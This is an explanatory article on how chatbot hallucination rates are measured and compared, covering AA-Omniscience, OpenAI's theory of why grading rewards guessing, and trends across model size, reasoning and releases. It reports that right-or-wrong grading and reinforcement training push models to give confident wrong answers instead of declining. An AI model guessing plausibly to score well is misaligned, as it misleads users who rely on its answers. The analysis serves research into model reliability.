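In May 2026, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cited the Tow Center's results and added, "They have not improved." Its evidence was Forum AI's study, which did not ask chatbots to trace excerpts. It also dated the Tow Center's test to the spring of 2024, but the Tow Center ran it in February 2025. It later said AI companies had released products into the midterm elections with "documented 35% misinformation rates, 60% citation-failure rates".

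Both rates came from tests of older products. The Tow Center had tested Grok 2 and the trial version of Grok 3, and by June de la Fuente and colleagues were testing Grok 4.3. NewsGuard's 35% figure was nine months old, and in February it had published a lower figure for January. Only a repeat of the Tow Center's test would show whether current chatbots are better at tracing an excerpt to its source.

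The Next Web's concern about voters was reasonable, and the voting test a month later gave it some support. But the best and worst chatbots in that test differed by 28 points, which a single rate for all of them hides. The test's results are also becoming dated, because it used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Google began moving Search to Gemini 4 in November.

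## Guessing, declining and the formula behind a hallucination rate

The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits gave more wrong answers in 2025 than in 2024 partly because they had stopped declining to answer. A model can always avoid a wrong answer by saying "I don't know", so testers must decide how to count that response. The formula they choose can change which of two models ranks higher. This is easiest to see in closed-book tests, in which a model answers from memory without retrieval.

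### Two formulas for the same answers

The wrong-answer share divides the number of wrong answers by all the questions asked. The conditional hallucination rate divides it by only the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

wrong-answer share = wrong / all questions

conditional hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

Suppose two models get the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
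|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 600 |
| Wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Declined | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong-answer share | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 29% (200 of 700) | 50% (200 of 400) |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 40% (200 of 500) | 25% (200 of 800) |

Model B is what model A would become if it learned the answers to 300 of the questions it used to decline. It makes no new mistakes, yet its conditional rate rises from 29% to 50%, because the denominator excludes questions answered correctly. The share of wrong answers among the questions it attempts falls.

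A model that never declines to answer has a conditional hallucination rate of 100% whether it gets one question wrong or 999. The chatbots NewsGuard tested in August 2025 never declined, so this formula would give them a rate of 100%, although they debunked the false story 65% of the time.

The conditional rate is still useful because it estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. Unlike the wrong-answer share, it doesn't depend on how many easy questions the test includes. If a tester removed 300 questions that model B had got right, its wrong-answer share would rise from 20% to 29% (200 of 700), but its conditional rate would stay at 50%. Conditional rates are harder to compare between models, though, because each model's rate comes from a different set of questions. Model B's 400 are probably harder than model A's 700.

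### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, uses the conditional rate in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. For the original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*), an automated system running GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The questions are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (the answer is Faulkner County). The researchers tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard, so the scores, like those on SimpleQA, are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions.

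The instructions ask the model to be clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A judge model then gives each answer one of four grades. For example, if the answer key gives the energy content of coal coke as 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "28.0" is wrong, "25" is partially correct, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Some of the grading is strict, so "1.5" is wrong for a software version if the key has "1.5.0".

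Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the conditional rate but not as wrong. The benchmark also has a net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer doesn't change it. Model A would score 10 and model B 40, so B would rank higher, as most users would want.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a conditional rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong (0.81 × 0.61). Claude 4.5 Haiku was more cautious, with a conditional rate of only 26%, but it still got more questions wrong (about 22%) than right (16%). A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a later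 version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and "saturated" ones, which nearly all good models now get right. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. It warns that scores are "not directly comparable" with those from the old version. Most models score lower on the new version, so a chart combining the two would make them appear to get worse when only the questions had changed.

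On the current results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. The other 9% are declined or partially correct. Its conditional rate is about 57% (12 of the 21 points not fully correct), or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. The model gives a wrong answer to about one question in eight, although a headline could read that the most accurate model on the test "hallucinates 57% of the time".

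Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, ties with another Gemini 4 model for the lowest conditional rate, 4%. A model's wrong-answer share cannot exceed its conditional rate, so Carbon gets at most about 4% of all questions wrong, far fewer than Fable 5.2. But it also answers fewer correctly. Its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the page, which limits its accuracy to about 66%. It must therefore decline or only partly answer roughly a third of the questions or more. A lawyer might still prefer Carbon if they can look up whatever it declines, but a quiz player would prefer Fable.

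LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Small models usually hold few obscure facts, so its rate is probably low because it declines most of the questions. The conditional rate alone doesn't show how much a model has learned, because a model can get a low rate by declining the questions it can't answer, whether those are a few or nearly all of them.

Artificial Analysis also builds the conditional rate into its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and 100 minus the conditional rate has a weight of 5%. As a result, a model's score can fall when it learns more answers. Fable 5.2 now declines or partly answers nine questions in every hundred. If it learned the answers to three of them and nothing else changed, it would gain 0.30 index points for accuracy but lose 0.48 because its conditional rate would rise from 57% to 67% (12 of 18).

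### Why training on text produces false statements

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave the most influential explanation of why models guess in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025). *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers define hallucinations as plausible false statements.

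The argument starts from the assumption that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them, but the assumption makes it possible to show that clean text wouldn't solve the problem.

The next premise is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rewards the model for giving each continuation the probability it has in real writing. A model would never make a false statement if it answered "I don't know" to everything or only copied out documents from its training data. Either kind of model would be bad at predicting new text, so pretraining doesn't lead to it.

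Training produces a model that states facts about as often as people do. In ordinary writing, a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", so the model will supply one even for someone whose birthday was not in its training text, and 364 of the 365 dates it could choose are wrong.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the kind of text the model trained on and half random plausible errors. Sort them by the model's own probabilities, labelling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false statements then has a lower limit:

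error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between how often statements above the 1/E line appear in the model's output and in real text. Pretraining should make δ small, because a model that produced such statements too often could improve its predictions by scaling their probabilities down.

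For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the sorter's cutoff of 1/364, so the sorter labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the pile, so the sorting error is one half. With one valid date, 364 errors and δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A date picked at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time.

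Unlike birthdays, spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, so the sorting error is tiny and the formula allows an error rate near zero. This fits how models behave, since they invent birthdays but rarely make spelling mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such unknown facts a model will encounter, using the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for questions or for declining to answer.

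The link between facts seen once and errors comes from a method for estimating the unseen that dates back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. The errors the result guarantees are on those missing birthdays. A model may well have memorized a birthday that appeared once, though it was trained on it less often than on Einstein's.

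In full, for facts with no pattern behind them, and with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term is large when N, the number of training examples, is small. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

These are lower limits, and they don't account for many of the errors models make. For example, models are known to invent references, even though publications are usually mentioned several times online and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation that the theorem about rare facts doesn't support.

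### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The theorems apply to a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce false statements, and could teach it to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

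OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two rows follow from its figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini scores two points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If the two models had the same knowledge, about 4% of o4-mini's extra guesses would have been right.

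The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t* and these scores:

- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means losing 1 point for a mistake, 75% means losing 3, and 90% means losing 9. AA-Omniscience uses the 50% penalty in its net score but doesn't state it to the model. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal to state them in the question and apply them to the main benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

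For the *Nature* version, they tested how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it declines. The wrong-answer shares here are the difference between the published accuracy and the score with a one-point penalty:

| | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
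|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but every model also lost right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. The result for zero is less impressive because they changed the safeguard for that case, so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

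Instructions alone also had a large effect. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right with no mention of scoring in the question and 46% when told to make its best guess. So two tests can give the same model different hallucination rates just because only one encourages it to decline.

This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing. It doesn't prove that models guess because developers tried to raise those scores, although that would be a natural result of choosing models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues themselves also raise a practical objection. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model can do well on a test that states one and still misjudge how much certainty a real user needs.

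### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that no training or grading can eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate, so one used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. Proofs of this kind typically rely on a diagonal argument. If all possible models and questions are numbered, the "true" answer to each question can be defined as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once.

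Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this work that models cannot fully correct themselves and need outside help, such as retrieval or human checking.

OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that could be built today from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to any question that the database and calculator can't answer. Their theorem implies that a language model that never errs must be badly calibrated, as measured by δ, but training after pretraining can make a model badly calibrated in this sense.

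The disagreement is partly about what "hallucination" means. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, so by their definition a model that says "I don't know" is also hallucinating. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theory treats anything absent from the source of the training text as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks. Most people who ask whether hallucination is inevitable want to know whether a model must tell them false things, and on that question OpenAI's reply is correct.

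The impossibility proof also gives no error rate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli show that a model will be wrong on infinitely many questions, but those could still be a tiny share of all possible questions, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but they are a vanishing share of the whole numbers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that errors are inevitable but argue that they can be made rare enough not to matter. A proof of this kind can't explain why one model gets 26% of SimpleQA wrong and another 75%.

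But the reply also has weaknesses. The program with the database avoids false statements by answering almost none of the questions people ask. Real models lose less usefulness than that. The safeguard, for example, lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, but it still left between 9% and 20% of answers wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that a model can decline when it is uncertain only if it can recognize its uncertainty. In the *Nature* experiment, with penalties of 3 and 9 points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. In another example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

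OpenAI argues that recognizing one's limits can be easier than being accurate, even for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned some has to estimate its confidence. LFM3-1.7B's low conditional rate is consistent with this argument. The Māori example also shows why the problem doesn't disappear as models learn more, since a model with partial knowledge of a subject has more borderline cases to judge.

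A model can also be confidently wrong with no way to detect it. If its training text repeats a false claim many times, the model may give that claim confidently and consistently, so asking it twice won't reveal the error. It can also misread a question whose ambiguity isn't obvious. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Retrieval can supply missing facts, but they point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

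Declining is also harder in a long answer. Each AA-Omniscience question calls for a single name, date or number, so the model either answers or declines. A biography or an AI Overview contains many claims, and the model would have to leave out only the doubtful ones. In Kalai and colleagues' theory, a long answer is an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they say it would be natural to count the falsehoods.

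## Model size, newer releases and longer reasoning: do false statements increase?

In May 2025 the *New York Times* published "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse". The story relied heavily on figures OpenAI had released the month before, in which two new models gave more false answers than an older one. People have repeated the claim ever since, usually without saying what "more powerful" means. A model can be more powerful because it is larger, because it reasons for longer before it answers, or because it is newer and its developer has improved many things at once. The evidence differs for each, and it also depends on which error rate is used, because the share of all questions that a model gets wrong can fall while its conditional hallucination rate rises. Except where stated, the models in the tests in this section answered from memory.

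### Larger models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *TruthfulQA* (2021), published before ChatGPT's release, tested models on questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Larger models generally gave fewer truthful answers than smaller ones from the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The best model in the test gave a false but informative answer 42% of the time, compared with 6% for a human participant.

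The smaller models scored well partly because they gave less informative answers, and TruthfulQA counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful. But on the multiple-choice version, where a model has to pick an answer, a GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was still 12% less truthful than one with 125 million. The larger models had apparently learned the misconceptions better. Many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model that predicts human writing better will also predict that claim better. For most facts, though, the true version is much more common in the training text than any false one, so a larger model should have an advantage.

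*From Loops to Oops* (2024) tested what models do when they run out of knowledge by asking models in the Pythia family, all trained the same way on the same data, for lists of facts. Larger models listed more correct facts, but when they ran out they made up new ones, whereas small models tended to repeat facts they had already given. On a second set of questions, which had no correct answers, made-up answers rose from about 15% of the total for models with under a billion parameters to over 30% for larger ones. Error rose under either rate, because the two rates are the same when there are no correct answers to exclude. The small models were no more honest, since they didn't say that they had never heard of the subject, and their repetitions were no more useful than made-up answers.

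The best-known study of this kind is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The early models often avoided a question. The later ones, which were larger and had more training to follow instructions, got more answers right but also gave many plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. Human checkers often missed these mistakes. Size and instruction training changed together in much of this comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from size alone.

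More recently, Jackson and colleagues used AA-Omniscience to compare models whose size is known because their developers publish the parameters. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the conditional rate didn't reliably fall. Two Nvidia models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than other models of similar or greater size.

If the conditional rate has nothing to do with size and accuracy rises with it, larger models must on average give fewer wrong answers, because

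wrong-answer share = conditional rate × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a small and a large model both guess on 70% of the questions they can't answer correctly. If the small model gets 15% of all questions right, it gets about 60% wrong, while a large model that gets 40% right gets 42% wrong. The large model makes fewer errors only because there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly.

People who argue that larger models make more false statements usually quote the conditional rate. Shrimpton (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of 94% on AA-Omniscience, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28%. Shrimpton also writes in the subtitle that GPT-5.5, at 86%, "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2. The ratio would probably be smaller if counted over all questions. GPT-5.5 got 57% right and gave wrong answers to 86% of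 the rest, which is about 37% of all questions. If GLM-5.2 got 25% right, it would have given wrong answers to 21% of all questions, and GPT-5.5 would have been wrong less than twice as often.

The comparison is also a weak test of size. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for any given word and GLM-5.2 uses roughly 40 billion of its own, so by that measure they are nearly the same size. They also come from different companies, which trained them differently. Claude Fable 5, which Shrimpton describes as one of the biggest models in the world, had a rate of 48%, well below DeepSeek's and GPT-5.5's.

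Tests with short questions could miss a problem that appears only in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and five models from two other families. The models wrote long factual answers, and automated checks looked for evidence for each claim. In every family, the larger models usually had more of their claims confirmed. But they also got worse as an answer went on, by a larger proportion than the small models did. The end-of-answer figures here follow from Chakrabarti's estimates of the starting rate and the relative increase.

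| Questions | Qwen3-0.6B: unconfirmed claims, start → end of answer | Qwen3-32B: unconfirmed claims, start → end of answer |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact++ | 63% → 72% | 11% → 28% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 97% → 99% | 14% → 45% |
| WildHallucinations (subjects from real chatbot conversations) | 89% → 92% | 45% → 85% |

The paper's opening sentence, "Bigger language models are less reliable," is misleading on these figures. The largest model was still more accurate than the smallest at the end of the answer on all three sets, though only slightly on the third. Its relative increase in errors is large partly because it starts from a low error rate, while a model that is wrong 97% of the time at the beginning can hardly get worse.

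Chakrabarti attributes this to earlier mistakes leading to later ones. Once a model has named the wrong university for someone, it has to continue from that sentence, and the graduation year it adds next will probably be wrong too. In Qwen3-8B, a false claim was 1.71 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.08 times in Qwen3-0.6B. Again, the ratio was higher in the larger model even though both underlying rates were lower. The chance of a false claim after a true one was 74% in Qwen3-0.6B and 29% in Qwen3-8B, and after a false one it was about 80% and about 50%. Someone reading a long answer from a large model has reason to be more suspicious of the later paragraphs, especially after spotting one error.

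On questions about obscure facts, larger models tend to have a lower wrong-answer share, but their conditional rate shows no pattern with size. The increases in the older tests came from questions about popular misconceptions, questions without an answer, and models that had become less likely to avoid a question.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The figures behind the *Times* story concerned three such models. OpenAI (2025) reported the results in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's safety tests. On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with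 16% for the older o1.

The same table in the system card also has each model's accuracy, which most of the coverage left out. The last three rows here follow from those figures:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 31 | 26 | −12 |

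This assumes that OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of all questions. The card doesn't state this, but under that assumption its SimpleQA figures imply that o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, which matches the figure in OpenAI's later post on SimpleQA. If the rate were a share of attempted answers, o1 would have declined 44% of the PersonQA questions and o3 12%, so o3 would still have declined far fewer.

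Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong, so its net score was slightly lower. Someone who could easily check the answers might still prefer o3. The extra 29 questions were probably harder, since o1 had declined them, so o3 may have been just as good as o1 on the questions that both attempted. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, which produces both more accurate claims and more false ones, and that more research is needed to find the cause. It expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less.

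On SimpleQA the difference between o3 and o1 was small. o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, while o1 got 47% right, 44% wrong and declined 9%. The *Times* also quoted o4-mini's error rate of 79% on this test, which is deliberately difficult. *21st April 2025* (2025), a post on Simon Willison's blog, questioned whether the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed not to have shared any further details of the test. Nobody outside the company can tell how obscure the PersonQA questions are, or whether the answer key has mistakes, as SimpleQA's does.

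Other PersonQA results make it harder to blame reasoning. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), one of the press reports from that April, also gives rates for two models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of the questions, almost as many as o3, and GPT-4.5 on 19%, slightly more than o1. Reasoning models therefore had both the lowest rate of the five (o1) and the two highest (o3 and o4-mini).

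However, reasoning training could plausibly increase guessing. If the training rewards only a correct final answer, "I don't know" earns nothing, just as it does on most benchmarks. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested this effect by giving models mathematics problems altered to have no answer, before and after ordinary reinforcement training. The training could reduce the models' refusal rate by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, and rewarding the model for saying so, restored much of the lost refusal behavior with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. This suggests that the guessing comes from the reward and not from the reasoning itself. But detecting that a mathematics problem lacks a necessary number is different from detecting that the model can't recall a fact, such as someone's birthplace, so the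 result may not apply to factual questions.

A better way to isolate reasoning is to run one model with different amounts of it. Artificial Analysis publishes scores for Claude Fable 5.2 at three settings:

| Reasoning setting | Right | Net score | Wrong (right minus net score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

More reasoning brought slightly more right answers and perhaps slightly fewer wrong ones. The conditional rate stayed between about 57% and 59%, a difference that rounding could easily produce. All three settings involve a lot of reasoning, so this comparison can't show what happens when a model goes from no reasoning to some. GPT-5's settings cover a wider range, and it guessed often at both ends. Jackson and colleagues put its minimal setting among the models that know a lot but guess too much, and its conditional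 rate at the high setting was 81%.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also compared two versions of the model on real ChatGPT prompts. The version that reasons before answering got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 9.6% for the version that answers straight away. Both could browse the web, so the reasoning version may have done better because it searched more thoroughly.

The *Times* also cited tests by the software company Vectara, which asks models to summarize documents and measures how many summaries contain something the document doesn't support. The story reported that leading companies had cut their rates to 1% or 2%, but that rates then rose with reasoning models, to 6.8% for o3 and 14.3% for DeepSeek's R1. But the press report from April lists another OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini at its high setting, at only 0.8%, lower than GPT-4.5 (1.2%) and GPT-4o (1.5%), which aren't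 reasoning models.

R1 is the more convincing case, because DeepSeek made it by training an existing model, V3, further in reasoning. Vectara measured a rate of 3.9% for V3, so R1's rate was more than three times as high. The test doesn't show that R1's additions were false, though, since an unsupported claim can still be true. Models with a lot of knowledge, or a tendency to reason about related matters, have more to add. That may be why small, cheap models do well on this test. On Vectara's leaderboard in May 2026, GPT-5.4 nano had a rate of 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, both near the top.

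Neither rate, therefore, rises or falls consistently with longer reasoning. o3 did worse than o1 on both, but the two models differ in more than how long they reason. When a single model reasons for longer, the rates barely change.

### Newer releases

Most people who say that hallucination is getting worse mean that newer models hallucinate more, since they use whatever companies have released recently. AA-Omniscience covers late 2025 to late 2026. The table compares an older and a newer model from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 results date from the test's launch in November 2025, and The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 results the following spring. The wrong-answer shares, and the conditional rates for the two Claude models, were calculated from the published scores.

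| | Right | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high setting | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum setting (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

In both pairs, the newer model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its conditional rate was higher. The same figures could therefore support a headline saying that hallucinations had increased or one saying that they had decreased. Fable 5.2 took the revised test, so its results aren't strictly comparable with Claude 4.1 Opus's. But removing the easy questions should have increased Fable's wrong answers, and correcting faulty questions probably reduced them by much less than the 19 points between the two models.

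Critics cite GPT-5.5 more than any other model. At the time of The Decoder's article, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, but its conditional rate was 86%, against 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of 100 questions, it got about 18 more right than GPT-5 and 12 fewer wrong, but it declined or partly answered only 6, compared with GPT-5's 12. So OpenAI had reduced the number of wrong answers by teaching the model more facts, without making it any better at declining questions it could not answer correctly.

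GPT-5.5 nearly always guesses on the 43% of questions it can't answer correctly. That matters for anyone who asks about subjects the model doesn't know, such as a lawyer looking up obscure cases, because many of their questions will be of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 guesses on only about a third of the questions it doesn't get right. If it got 45% of all questions right, for example, it would give wrong answers to about 20% of them.

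Google's models went in the opposite direction. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro declined only about 1% of SimpleQA questions when it had no safeguard. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a conditional rate of 50%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% on the revised version. The change in questions can't explain a drop of that size, because removing easy questions barely affects the conditional rate. Google presumably trained the newer models to decline, which shows that a developer can change this behaviour between releases.

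Newer models also aren't always more reliable on facts than older ones from other companies. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, although both are more than a year newer and stronger on general tests. The newer models may still be better at programming or mathematics.

The wrong-answer share has fallen with newer releases in the model families that have figures. The conditional rate has not moved consistently across companies. It rose at OpenAI, fell steeply at Google, and both rose and fell at Anthropic.

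### What the developers' own figures show

OpenAI's system cards mostly use two other measures: the share of claims that are wrong, and the share of responses with at least one major error, both on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. In the GPT-5 card, with web browsing on for every model, 12.7% of o3's claims and 12.9% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The share of responses with a major error fell further, from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for that version of GPT-5. Its responses contained 7.2 correct claims on average, compared with o3's 7.7, so it didn't reduce errors by saying much less.

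Aigazine gives later figures from the GPT-5.2 card:

| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 was better than both. The figures in this table aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The reasoning version of GPT-5 appears in both cards, with 4.5% of its claims wrong in one and 1.1% in the other, yet the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The prompts, the grading or the way of splitting a response into claims must have changed. A chart that ran from 12.7% for o3 to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would exaggerate the progress, because a good part of the drop came from the change in measurement.

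The two measures can also give different results for a single release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's individual claims were about 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because GPT-5.5 puts more facts into each one. For example, if a response has 10 claims, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, it has a 34% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.96¹⁰). If the next model cuts the chance of error per claim to 3.1% but writes 13 claims, its responses will contain more correct claims but will be just as likely to contain an error.

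*GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, notes that OpenAI tested for hallucinations using conversations that users had flagged. These test a model where its predecessors failed, so the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI used similar conversations for GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model that became ChatGPT's default. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on them than GPT-5.3 Instant, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Some improvement on the flagged conversations could happen by chance, because if users flagged a conversation after an older model made an unlucky slip, any model that tries again will probably do better.

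Anthropic's results fit the idea that a very capable model can learn to withhold answers it is unsure of. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge across languages. Mythos Preview had the lowest share of wrong answers in the comparison, 12.1%, and replied that it was unsure 55.2% of the time. If the rest of its answers were right, its accuracy was about 33%, or almost three right answers for every wrong one, and its conditional rate was about 18%. Many users would still find it tiresome for a model to be unsure about more than half of their questions.

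The card also reports how models handled questions that assume something untrue. Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the more capable models in this group were harder to mislead.

### Invented references and other known weaknesses

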